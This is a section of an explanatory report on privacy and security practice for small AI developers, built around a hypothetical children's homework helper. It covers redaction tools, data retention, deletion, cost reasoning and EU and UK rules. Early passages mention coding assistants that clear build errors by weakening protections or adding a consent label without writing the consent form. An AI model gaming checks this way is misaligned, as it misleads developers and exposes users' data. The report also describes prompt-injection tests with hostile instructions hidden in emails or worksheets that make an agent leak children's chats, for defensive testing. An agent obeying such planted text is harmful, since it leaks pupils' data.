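Zhang and colleagues want platforms to rely less on documentation. They propose checks that run before an agent goes online, ready-made attack tests, and records that trace an agent's answers to their sources. They did not test any of these proposals in their interview study.

A build-time check examines a program while the platform prepares it to run, and blocks publication if a protection is missing. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the platform blocks code from reading a database unless the code is labelled as requiring users' consent. But if the homework helper's makers ask their coding assistant to clear the error, it may add the label without writing the consent form. In Deng and colleagues' study of vibe-coded applications, assistants sometimes cleared errors by weakening a protection. A check is more reliable if the platform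 can confirm the fact itself, for instance by testing whether a key in the code works.

False alarms would be the main problem for platforms. If Hugging Face had blocked all 936 applications that Gu and colleagues' tool flagged for log leaks, it would have caught 176 real leaks but also stopped about 760 harmless applications. Their owners would complain, and some would move to a host without checks. Hiding registered secrets in logs, as GitHub does, would prevent many of the same leaks without blocking any applications.

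Platforms already use simple versions of this idea. GitHub stops uploads that contain keys it recognises, and Google refuses Gemini requests made with unrestricted keys. These examples show that such checks are practical at a very large scale, but not how many thefts they prevent. Zhang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that automatic checks may improve the security of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).

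For the attack tests, a platform would supply a simulated environment, such as a fake email service with hostile instructions hidden in the messages. Developers could then see whether their agent obeys an attacker without risking real data. The makers of the homework helper might get 50 worksheets containing similar instructions and a database of invented pupils, and check whether the helper leaks a chat.

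Running each worksheet five times would take 250 requests, or about 63 cents per project at a quarter of a cent per request. One developer can easily afford that, but Lovable's users start roughly a million projects a week, and testing them all would cost about $625,000 a week. A platform could save most of that by testing only published agents that can use tools.

Scanners such as garak and Promptfoo already run similar tests, so the only new step would be for the platform to set them up. That could make a large difference, since very few of the popular agents that Dai and colleagues examined had such tests. Hipako's image leak was fixed after a garak scan, which is slight evidence that showing developers a flaw leads them to fix it, although Hipako's developer already knew about security. As with any scanner, a pass would not prove that an agent is safe.

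Traceable outputs would help after something had gone wrong. The platform would keep a tamper-evident record of which documents, stored memories and tools contributed to each answer. If the helper leaked a pupil's chat, its makers could see that the model had read a particular worksheet just before it fetched the chat. They could then tell whether the fault lay in their own tool or in the platform's service, though the record would not prove which sentence had caused the leak.

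Nobody appears to have tested this with small developers. Nguyen and colleagues favour a related idea, the AI bill of materials, which lists the parts of a product but not the sources of each answer. Storing the records would cost platforms money, and the records could leak. A full history of the homework helper's answers would contain the children's chats, and thousands of hosted applications already write their users' text to logs. To be safe, the record would have to identify chats by number without copying them, be visible only to the helper's makers, and expire after a set time.

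## Privacy tools and advice for small teams

The homework helper's two makers decide which children's data could leak, whatever a hosting platform records. They choose what to collect, what to send to the API platform, how long to keep chats, what to tell families and how to delete a pupil's data. Free tools can help with each choice, but the makers still have to understand their own product.

| Choice | Tool | Skill needed | What the tool leaves uncovered |
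|---|---|---|---|
| What to collect | A guided questionnaire | Describing how the product works | Whether the answers are wise |
| What to send to the model provider | Redaction software | Testing it on realistic chats | Missed names, and details that identify a child without a name |
| What to send to the model provider | A model on the pair's own computer | Running a server with enough memory | The pair's own database and logs |
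| What to publish about pupils | Differential privacy | Some statistics | The chats themselves |
| How long to keep chats | Automatic expiry in the database | Knowing where copies exist | Logs, backups and the provider's copies |
| What to tell users | A policy generator | Knowing what the program really does | Whether the program does what the policy promises |
| How to delete | A deletion script | Tracing one pupil's data everywhere | Copies at other companies |

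### Which risks come first

Developers have no agreed list of privacy priorities. For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in mid-2024 and asked them to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. Only nine of the developers worked at small or very small organisations. Google partly funded the research.

| Risk | Ranked first (of 25) | Ranked last (of 25) |
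|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as deepfakes | 7 | 5 |
| Poor management of collected data | 7 | 4 |
| Models memorising and leaking data | 7 | 6 |
| Unintended use of people's prompts | 3 | 6 |
| Attacks that extract data from a model | 1 | 4 |

The developers produced 23 different rankings. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, so 25 people ranking them at random would also produce about 23 different orders. The only hint of agreement is that just one person ranked attacks on the model first.

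Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the developers built different products and the researchers did not say whether to consider harm to users, developers or businesses. The developers also used conflicting rules. Several put data management high because its failures cause other problems, while one put it low because companies already know how to do it. That argument would mislead a small team, since a known remedy does not protect a team that hasn't applied it. The risk closest to the homework helper's situation, a provider using pupils' questions for something else, drew the fewest comments.

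Klymenko and colleagues then showed the developers 19 protections. The developers were familiar with most of them, but few reported using anything beyond basic methods such as removing names from data. When asked what would help, 14 wanted clearer regulations, standards or guidelines, 11 wanted better tools and 10 wanted more education. One said "clear direction and clear advice" was missing.

Worrying about privacy doesn't always lead developers to protect it either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, found that 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking personal data. Developers who were more concerned were somewhat more likely to remove sensitive details before prompting, but no more likely to use safeguards.

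Developers wanted advice specific to AI before these studies. For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies who had done privacy work on consumer AI products. For most, privacy work meant meeting the minimum that laws and company policies required. The homework helper's makers have no compliance department to tell them what that minimum is. The practitioners' checklists and automated audits were not designed for AI, and they wanted guidance that fitted their own product.

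### Choosing what to collect

*PrivacyAkinator* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a research tool of the same name that offers product-specific guidance as multiple-choice questions. The researchers started from PRAM, a set of worksheets that the US standards agency NIST publishes for assessing privacy risks, and watched 12 novices try to use it. One spent ten minutes on how a product collects data, then rushed the rest and missed that it shared data with other companies. Others had thought about user consent but left it out because the worksheets didn't prompt them to include it.

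A developer using PrivacyAkinator first describes the product in a sentence or two. A language model expands this into a list of features, which the developer can correct, and then generates up to 25 questions based on privacy decisions that the researchers extracted from about 7,000 news articles. For example, the homework helper's makers might have to choose whether to keep chats until the end of a session, for 30 days or until the pupil closes the account. The answers fill in a diagram of where data goes and a draft of the NIST worksheet.

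Li and colleagues tested PrivacyAkinator with 24 people, most of whom rated themselves beginners in privacy. Each person completed one task with it and one with the PRAM worksheet on system design, in random order. The scenarios included a Zoom feature that tracked whether people were paying attention to a meeting.

| Average result | PRAM worksheet | PrivacyAkinator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 35.8 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
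| Design decisions recorded | 12.9 | 28.9 |
| Share of key decisions covered | 42.6% | 89.3% |

Li and colleagues describe the last row as 47% more key decisions. The difference is actually 47 percentage points, so coverage more than doubled.

The comparison favours PrivacyAkinator in some ways. Participants only have to select from options the tool writes, so the count partly measures what the language model suggested. The scenarios were well-known controversies, and the tool's questions came from news coverage of similar ones, so it may do less well on an obscure product. The researchers' own group also chose which decisions counted as key.

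A developer can also record a decision about every privacy topic and still choose badly, for example by selecting "keep chats forever" for retention. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and one participant said that answering ready-made questions could "shut off the thinking part of your brain". Nobody has tested whether people who use the tool go on to build more private products.

The homework helper may not need to store chats at all. The pair wanted it to remember what a pupil struggled with last week, and a list of topics, such as "long division" and "commas", would be enough for that. The helper could also use a nickname and a school year instead of a full name and date of birth. These changes need no special software, and they make later choices easier.

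### Redacting what goes to the model

The API platform still receives each question, and children may type their names, schools or phone numbers into it. Redaction software looks for these identifiers and replaces them before the text leaves the pair's server. Microsoft's Presidio, a free program, uses fixed patterns to find identifiers such as email addresses and a language-processing model to recognise names. Redaction software is of little use unless it runs on the pair's own computer, because cloud redaction services must receive the private text before they can clean it (*SurrogateShield*, 2026).

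Even a good redactor leaves identifiers in many chats. If it catches each identifier with probability *r*, independently of the others, it catches all *n* identifiers in a chat with probability *r*^*n*. A redactor that catches 95% of identifiers would fully clean only about 36% (0.95^20) of chats with 20 identifiers. To fully clean 95% of those chats, it would have to catch about 99.7% of identifiers.

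Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, tested redactors on 200 maths tutoring conversations with schoolchildren, half from a service with short chats and half from one with longer lessons. Public tests are unlikely to use chats much closer to the homework helper's than these. The last column applies the formula to the study's results.

| Redactor | Conversations | Identifiers caught | Chance of fully cleaning 20 |
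|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, default settings | Short | 82.4% | 2% |
| Presidio, default settings | Long | 90.6% | 14% |
| Specially trained local system | Short | 97.8% | 64% |
| Specially trained local system | Long | 97.7% | 63% |

The test counted an identifier as caught if the redactor marked any part of it, so the true figures may be worse. But misses are probably not independent. Suppose the 20 identifiers are four names that each appear five times, and the redactor catches either every appearance of a name or none. With a 95% catch rate, it would fully clean 81% of chats instead of 36%. It would still miss one identifier per chat on average, but the misses would be concentrated in fewer chats, each exposing a name five times.

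Testing whole documents avoids the assumption of independence. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested redactors on 1,067 police reports. Presidio left at least one name in 71.3% of them, and Privacy Filter, a free redactor that OpenAI released in April 2026, did so in 66.6%. Walia and colleagues' own tool left names in 2.1%, but they had improved it using the same reports. The tool relies on GPT-4.1 in the cloud, so it wouldn't help a developer who wants to keep names away from a model provider.

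Police reports are longer and contain more names than most homework questions, and Presidio does far better on tidy text. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), it caught every identifier in a sample program that turned résumés into profiles, while fixed patterns alone caught 88.9%. The fastest design that caught everything took about 13 milliseconds, compared with nine seconds for the language model's answer, so redaction adds too little delay to justify skipping it.

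Personal details are harder to remove from text typed by children. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) reports 159 names left in 1,000 sessions that a tutoring company had already cleaned with a customised version of Presidio. In examples modelled on these failures, Presidio recognised the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and recognised the name in "Hi Alex" only when a comma followed.

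Presidio also removed a lot of mathematics. Of the 4,648 messages it redacted, 65% contained a redaction that the researchers' language model flagged as wrong. In one case, Presidio apparently mistook the digits of a long decimal for a driving licence number. *Redact or Keep?* found that only 15% of Presidio's redactions were correct in the short chats and 30% in the long ones. A helper that receives "what is [PHONE NUMBER] divided by 7?" can't answer, and its makers would probably switch the redactor off.

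The specially trained system avoids most of these errors by having small models flag possible identifiers and a larger one select which to remove. The researchers trained it on 1,105 hand-labelled conversations, and labelling that many is more work than most two-person teams could manage. Asking a general model to find the identifiers is not an adequate substitute. Given whole conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 77% of identifiers in the short chats and 39% in the long ones. Another model in the study also missed more as conversations grew longer, so checking each message as it arrives may work better than cleaning a long chat afterwards.

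### Privacy Filter and the details it misses

Privacy Filter is easier to start with because it runs on a laptop and one command returns a cleaned version of a sentence. OpenAI (2026) reports in the model card that the tool catches 98% of private tokens in a large set of artificial examples. This figure doesn't belong in the formula above because it counts tokens rather than whole identifiers. The tool did worse on other text, catching 80% of private tokens in artificial legal and medical questions until OpenAI trained it further on similar examples.

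It also depends heavily on the surrounding words. In a separate set of artificial examples, OpenAI compared bare identifiers with ones that followed a description of what they were.

| Identifier | Caught with no clue | Caught after a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 99% |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% |
| Address | 21% | 41% |

OpenAI says in its announcement that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool". The filter has very little context when a pupil answers a question with only a street address. OpenAI advises extra caution in education and recommends human review for sensitive uses, but such review isn't practical when a child is waiting for an answer.

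Some private details have no standard form. Privacy Filter looks for eight categories, including names, addresses and passwords, but none would cover "my mum is in hospital and I'm the only girl in the chess club", even though classmates could identify the child from it. People also disagree about such details. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people redacted documents by hand. They matched the researchers on 89.4% of the details that always need removing, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context. The researchers work for A10 Networks, a security company, but this result doesn't favour any product.

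Redaction is therefore worth adding as a second layer, after the pair have reduced the data they send. Their program doesn't need to attach a pupil's account name to each question, and they can ask children, in a note beside the text box, not to type their full name or address. Before turning a redactor on, the pair should test it on about a hundred invented questions, including some with lower-case names and many with arithmetic.

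### Local models and differential privacy

If the helper's main model ran on the pair's own computer, no API platform would receive the questions, but the pair would need suitable hardware and have to maintain it. *Redact or Keep?* ran its whole system, including a model with 31 billion parameters, on a single laptop, but that laptop had 128 gigabytes of memory and didn't have to serve many pupils at once. Running the model locally also wouldn't stop a thief from copying the pair's own database.

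Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell much about any one person from the published result. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection. Including or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε.

Suppose 200 pupils asked about fractions this month and the pair want to publish that number. If they count each pupil once and use the standard noise for ε = 1, the published figure will be off by more than three only about 5% of the time. Publishing ten such counts about the same pupils weakens the protection, because the total ε can rise to 10. The limit is then *e*^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to guarantee much privacy.

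Nine of the developers in *We are not Future-ready* commented on differential privacy. Several considered it the best method available, but others struggled to balance privacy against accuracy. It is mostly of little use for the homework helper, because the language model must receive the pupil's actual question and noise would distort it.

### Setting a time limit

Deleting chats after a set time reduces how much a single leak can expose. If pupils hold 100 chats a day, a helper that never deletes anything will store 36,500 after a year, while one with a 30-day limit will store about 3,000. Many databases can delete old records automatically, and a coding assistant can write a nightly script for those that can't.

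Finding all the copies is the hard part. If the pair keep each nightly backup for 90 days, a chat deleted from the database on day 30 stays in a backup until about day 120. Error logs may contain the same text, and the API platform has its own retention terms. The pair can reduce how long chats are kept by storing backups for only a week or two and leaving pupils' words out of the logs. They should then tell families the longest time any copy is kept, rather than the database's 30-day limit.

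### Informal promises and written notices

A policy generator produces a privacy policy from a developer's answers to a form. It takes minutes and needs no legal training, but it can't check whether the answers are true. If a developer enters "30 days" as the retention period and never sets up the deletion, the policy will contain a false statement. *AudAgent* (2025) presents a tool that checks what an AI agent does with data against its privacy policy.

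Some developers prefer to reassure users personally. One developer interviewed by Zhang, Xu and colleagues promised to avoid reading users' data whenever possible. A formal policy might seem out of place in a group chat with people the developer sees as peers, and developers who rarely read other companies' policies have little reason to expect anyone to read theirs.

Users can learn more from a developer's frank message than from ten pages of legal text, and admitting that the team can read their chats is more honest than many privacy policies. But a message in a chat group doesn't reach people who join later, and it is hard to check afterwards what the developer said. A promise about the developer's own behaviour also doesn't cover the API platform, the hosting service or anyone who later takes over the project.

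A ten-year-old can't judge a privacy promise, and the parents may never hear of it. The law also requires more than a promise. In the United States, COPPA generally requires services aimed at children under 13 to post a notice and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. Europe's GDPR requires organisations to tell people who receives their data and how long they will keep it, or how they will decide that.

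An informal promise can't replace a written notice, but the notice can be just as informal. In four or five sentences, the homework helper's sign-up page could tell parents which company's model answers the questions, that both developers can read stored chats, when the chats are deleted, and where to write to have them deleted sooner. The page can link to a longer policy. The developers should write the short version themselves, because if they can't finish a sentence, they have found something they don't know about their own product.

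### Deleting one pupil's data

When a parent asks for deletion, the pair need to find everything that belongs to one child. If every chat, uploaded worksheet and list of topics carries the child's pupil number, they can find the records easily and delete them all with one script. The search is very slow if some records carry only a name that the child spelled three different ways.

Backups need a separate step because restoring last week's copy would also restore the deleted child's records. The usual solution is to keep a list of deleted pupils' numbers, without names, and run the deletion script for each of them after any restoration. The pair also have to ask the API platform to delete any files they stored there.

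If the pair had trained a model on pupils' chats, deletion would be much harder. Several developers in *We are not Future-ready* knew of machine unlearning, which is meant for this situation, but considered it complex and unreliable, and one called it a last resort. The pair can avoid the problem by never training on the chats.

They can test the rest in an afternoon. They create a fictional pupil with an unusual name, ask a few questions, upload a worksheet and run the deletion script. Then they search the database, stored files and logs for the name.

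## Time, cost and responsibility

Testing whether an AI homework helper deletes a pupil's data takes an afternoon, and many security courses and scanners are free. Small developers can understandably still skip this work, because they have other uses for the time and most of the harm from a leak falls on other people.

### Whose losses count

Suppose a security task costs *c* in money and time, and lowers the chance of a loss *L* from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The task is worth doing if:

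(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

The homework helper's makers could spend ten hours limiting what the helper can reach. At $40 an hour, that costs $400. Say it cuts the chance of a leak this year from 10% to 5%, and that a leak would cost the pair $5,000 in repairs and lost subscriptions and the pupils' families another $20,000. (All these numbers are invented, and a child's privacy is hard to price.)

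| Losses counted | Loss from a leak | Expected saving | Cost of the work | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair's own | $5,000 | $250 | $400 | No |
| The pair's and the families' | $25,000 | $1,250 | $400 | Yes |

The pair would do the work if they counted just over 15% of the families' loss as their own, whether because of concern for the families, fear of losing customers or legal liability. They would also do it if a tool cut the job to six hours, because the cost would fall to $240.

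However, liability can't cost the pair more than they own, so if they have less than $8,000 between them, the threat of a larger claim won't make the work financially worthwhile.

If there is a 70% chance that the pair will abandon the helper before anyone uses it, the expected saving falls to 30% of $1,250, or $375, and waiting makes sense even when they count everyone's losses. But this only justifies waiting until shortly before real pupils start typing in their names, because the expected saving rises to the full $1,250 once they do.

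### Hipako's clients

Hipako's founders described the same problem to Krog and colleagues. "No one pays you for having the best secure product," one founder said. The startup had to spend most of its time finding out what clients needed and building features to meet those needs, even though one founder has a strong background in cybersecurity and considers security part of good engineering.

The clients did care about their data. They were suspicious of the large companies that supply language models, although many stored their files with those companies. They also wanted the product to work smoothly with their Google or Microsoft accounts. The founders found this inconsistent, since a contract already restricted what the cloud company could do with clients' data.

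The clients' question was reasonable, although the founders are right that sending data to a supplier is nothing new. A client's contract with Google covers the client's own account, but the startup has a separate account, possibly on different terms. Google's terms can vary considerably, as its free Gemini tier shows.

Clients' trust also influenced which suppliers Hipako considered. A startup that needs a database can build its own, use a specialist such as Supabase or choose a well-known company such as Google. One founder said Google was easier to explain to clients than Supabase. A large supplier provides a basic level of security that a startup would struggle to match. But clients who judge by reputation favour a well-known supplier, and they can't see whether the startup has given its AI agent too much access.

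This is one company's account, and Hipako had both security expertise and researchers helping it. A startup without either would probably find it even harder to make time for security.

### Security after the first customers

Startup developers and founders in Turkey described a similar order of priorities. Keküllüoğlu and Acar (2022) interviewed 16 of them between August and November 2021 for *We are a startup to the core*. Nine of their companies had ten or fewer employees. The companies built many kinds of software, including some AI products.

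When the interviewer asked what mattered in developing software, participants talked about solving a problem, speed and maintainable code, but rarely mentioned security or privacy. One said that tests mattered less than speed because a test written today would be irrelevant when requests changed tomorrow. Another said there was "no such thing as security in the first phase" of a startup, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was selling security or lying.

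All the companies used other people's code libraries, but only two participants said they considered security when choosing one. Six mentioned security tests. Keküllüoğlu and Acar saw no sign that companies with more sensitive products were more likely to run them, although 16 companies are too few to rule out a difference.

Participants also disagreed about who was responsible for risks. Half said several parties shared responsibility. Three named the businesses that bought their product, and one held users solely responsible because they could refuse permissions or stop using the app. Another considered security partly the customer's job because the software ran behind the customer's own firewall. Such a division can work only if the customer knows about it and doesn't assume the startup has taken care of security.

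Developers can overlook costs that fall on someone else. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups. The interviews focused on bias and reliability and took place before today's language models were available. An executive at a medical diagnostics startup called the blind spots in its model "low risk" because a mistake might lead to a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60, but the startup would not pay the difference.

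Several interviewees relied on a person to catch the model's mistakes, but Hopkins and Booth cite research showing that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone. Money also limited what the companies could check. One company could afford to keep every version of its data and models only because Google had given it cloud credits. Saved versions help a team find which change caused a fault, so even a small subsidy can pay for a useful safeguard.

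### Small products and automated attacks

A developer who thinks nobody will attack a small product will estimate the benefit of security work at close to zero. If the homework helper's makers believed their ten hours would lower the risk by one percentage point instead of five, the expected saving would be only $250, even counting the families' losses.

Automated attacks make this belief dangerous. In 2021, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks put 320 deliberately vulnerable servers online as bait. Attackers broke into 80% of them within 24 hours and all of them within a week, even though the servers had no users or reputation. The servers had weak passwords, so the experiment shows how quickly attackers find easy targets. It doesn't measure how often they break into well-protected servers.

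Suppose it costs an attacker $100 to scan 100,000 websites for exposed API keys, and one site in 1,000 has a key worth $50. The scan would find 100 keys worth $5,000 in total. The attacker would have no reason to skip small sites, because checking one more costs a tenth of a cent. Truffle Security found thousands of exposed Google keys with a similar scan.

The belief is more reasonable for attacks that take individual effort. Someone who wants to poison a worksheet has to learn how the homework helper works, and may decide that a few hundred pupils' chats aren't worth it. The pair could therefore start with faults a program can find from outside, such as leaked keys, open databases and outdated software. They would still need to restrict the helper's access to chats, because a curious pupil may try a trick no professional attacker would bother with.

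### Contracts and shared responsibility

Cloud companies usually describe security as a shared responsibility. They protect their buildings, machines and basic services, while the customer controls passwords, settings, permissions and what the application does with data. Some of the independent developers in China assumed that a supplier with a good reputation would take care of both parts.

For the homework helper, the division might look like this:

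| Failure | Who can best prevent it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the host's own systems exposes its customers' databases | The host | Pupils and the pair |
| The pair leave their database open to the public | The pair, or the host through a safe default | Mostly pupils |
| A thief uses the pair's API key | The pair, with help from the platform's spending limits | Mostly the pair |
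| A worksheet makes the helper leak a chat | The pair | Mostly pupils |

Suppliers' terms often limit what a customer can recover after a failure, and a two-person team can rarely negotiate them. The pair can still check what the supplier promises about data use, retention and breach notice. A contract also can't transfer all of the pair's legal duties. If they decide why and how the helper uses children's data, the GDPR makes them responsible for protecting it, even when another company stores it.

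### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers anyone who supplies an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its heaviest duties, including cybersecurity, apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

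The homework helper is probably not high-risk while children use it at home for explanations. That could change if a school adopted it, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use, and the law also lists systems that schools use to evaluate what pupils have learned.

If the pair run the helper as a small business with pupils in the EU, these rules apply:

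| Rule | Does it cover the helper? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: mark generated content so that software can recognise it | Probably | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI Act: support staff's understanding of AI | Yes | February 2025, in a milder form since July 2026 |
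| AI Act: cybersecurity and other high-risk duties | Only if its use becomes high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR: protect personal data and report serious breaches | Yes | May 2018 |

Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the postponement did not cover the duty to disclose the use of AI. A sentence above the chat box would meet that duty. None of the AI Act duties that now apply to the helper would make the pair close an open database, but the GDPR would, because it requires security suited to the risk. The GDPR also generally requires an organisation to tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

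Developers of image generators have a more demanding duty. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited supplying a system whose purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes, including those by solo developers, if people can foreseeably use them this way and they lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation mentions guardrails, content filters and ways to report misuse. Under the regulation, what is reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the system.

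The Act also affects what small developers can expect from suppliers. A business that rebrands another company's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, can take on the original provider's duties, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Suppose the pair had bought a ready-made tutoring chatbot and adapted it to score exams. The company that made it would have to give them documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing. But if its terms clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, it would not have to provide any of this, and the pair could have to meet their new duties without its help.

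A company that supplies only a component of a high-risk system, such as a language model, must state in a written agreement what information and access it will give the system's maker. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

Small firms can use a shorter form for a high-risk system's technical documentation, take a simplified approach to quality management, and get priority access to regulatory "sandboxes", where they can test a product under a regulator's supervision. Their maximum fines are also lower. For many breaches, including failure to disclose AI, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is the lower of the two, so a business with €100,000 in turnover would risk at most €3,000.

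Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only gained time. This criticism is fair for firms with high-risk products, which must still do most of the same work later. Most small developers would never have had to do that work and mainly need to find out which rules don't apply to them. The Commission's free AI Act Service Desk and online compliance checker can help.

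### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products, whether or not they contain AI. Most of the rules, including duties to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities, apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*.

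Many small AI products fall outside the Act. Under the Commission's guidance, which the law firm Lewis Silkin quotes, websites and software that merely runs remotely are not themselves products. The homework helper's demo page is therefore probably exempt. If the pair sold a phone app, the app would be a product, and the server behind it could be covered too. Open-source software is covered only when someone supplies it commercially, for example by charging for it. A developer who shares code on GitHub without commercial intent generally has no duties under the Act.

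The reporting duty applies to products already on the market, even those their makers no longer support. But it covers only problems the maker knows about, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains, and makers don't have to search their old products for them. This spares small developers a lot of work, but developers who don't look for problems may have none to report. The Act exempts micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, which is sensible because a small team may have nobody working when the first complaint arrives.

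The Commission wrote its guidance with small firms in mind and included many examples and flowcharts. The guidance is more than 80 pages long and not legally binding, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Reading it at three minutes a page takes four hours, or $160 of the pair's time, and they may find that the Act doesn't cover their website. A one-page test of who is covered would help more small firms.

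### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is closer to what a small developer needs because it covers securing AI systems in general. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on it in 2025, and then a full European standard, EN 304 223.

The code's 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should assess threats, control access, test before release, monitor how the system behaves and delete data safely at the end. They should also keep track of their models, data and prompts, and be able to justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model or component.

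For the homework helper, this would mean a short threat model, a list of the models and services it uses, a test of whether one pupil can reach another's chats, and a plan for telling families about a breach. The code assigns duties to different roles, such as the developer who builds a system, the operator who runs it and the custodian who controls its data. The pair fill all three roles, so they can't leave these duties to someone else. A companion guide applies the principles to example systems, including a chatbot built on another company's model.

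There seems to be no published survey of how many small developers use the code or the EU's compliance checker. Earlier experience with privacy law suggests that legal duties get developers' attention but long documents put them off. Participants in the Turkish study often brought up the country's data protection law. One chief executive told customers that he had spoken to a lawyer before he spoke to the developers. His company's technical chief had downloaded about 100 documents from the regulator's website and read them on the road and at bus stops. Others wanted to comply but struggled with the amount of text.

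Hopkins and Booth seem to disagree, since they report that privacy laws had little effect on most of their interviewees. But three of the eight people they count as unaffected had avoided collecting identifiable personal data in order to comply with the GDPR, so the law may have affected interviewees more than they recognised. A listed company in the study spent over six months of engineering time on compliance, which few startups could spare, and found that it handled data better as a result.

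### Legal protection for following a standard

Keküllüoğlu and Acar suggest that minimum legal standards could do for security what data protection law had begun to do for privacy. Lawmakers could go further and create a safe harbour, which would protect developers who meet a set standard from some legal claims. Ohio's safe harbour, in place since 2018, gives businesses that follow a recognised security framework a defence against certain data breach lawsuits.

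The case for a safe harbour is strongest when a developer is already close to doing the work. Suppose a leak from the homework helper would cost families $20,000, and its makers would legally owe them $2,000 of that. An effective standard costs $400 to follow and halves the risk, as before. The table also includes a checklist that costs $100 and doesn't reduce the risk.

| The pair's choice | Their expected cost | Families' expected loss after compensation |
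|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $700 | $1,800 |
| Follow the standard without legal protection | $750 | $900 |
| Follow the standard with legal protection | $650 | $1,000 |
| Complete the useless checklist with legal protection | $600 | $2,000 |

Without protection from liability, the pair save $50 by doing nothing. If following the standard protects them, they save $50 by following it instead. The families' expected loss then falls from $1,800 to $1,000, even though the families can no longer claim compensation. A beginner can also tell from a standard when the work is finished, but not from a vague duty to be "reasonable".

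The last row shows the main argument against the idea. If the checklist earns the same protection, the pair will choose it because it is cheapest, and the families will end up worse off than if the pair had done nothing. Real standards can become more like the checklist as attacks change, or because firms lobby for easy terms. Protection also matters little to developers who don't expect anyone to sue them, which may be true of most makers of small free apps.

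A 2025 Texas law avoids part of this problem. It protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a breach if they maintain a suitable security programme, but customers can still claim compensation for actual losses. Firms with fewer than 20 employees only have to meet simplified requirements, such as password rules and staff training. These measures are affordable, but they would not stop a poisoned worksheet from leaking a chat.

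Under the AI Act's milder arrangement, developers of high-risk systems who follow official European standards are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, although users can still sue them. Delays in writing those standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which shows the weakness of relying on standards.

A safe harbour for small AI developers is worth trying if it leaves compensation in place, expires unless lawmakers renew it, and depends on results that someone else can check, not on a signed statement that the developer takes security seriously. The homework helper's makers, for example, could show that their public code contains no working keys, that one pupil's account can't fetch another's chats, and that a deleted pupil's name no longer appears in the database or logs.
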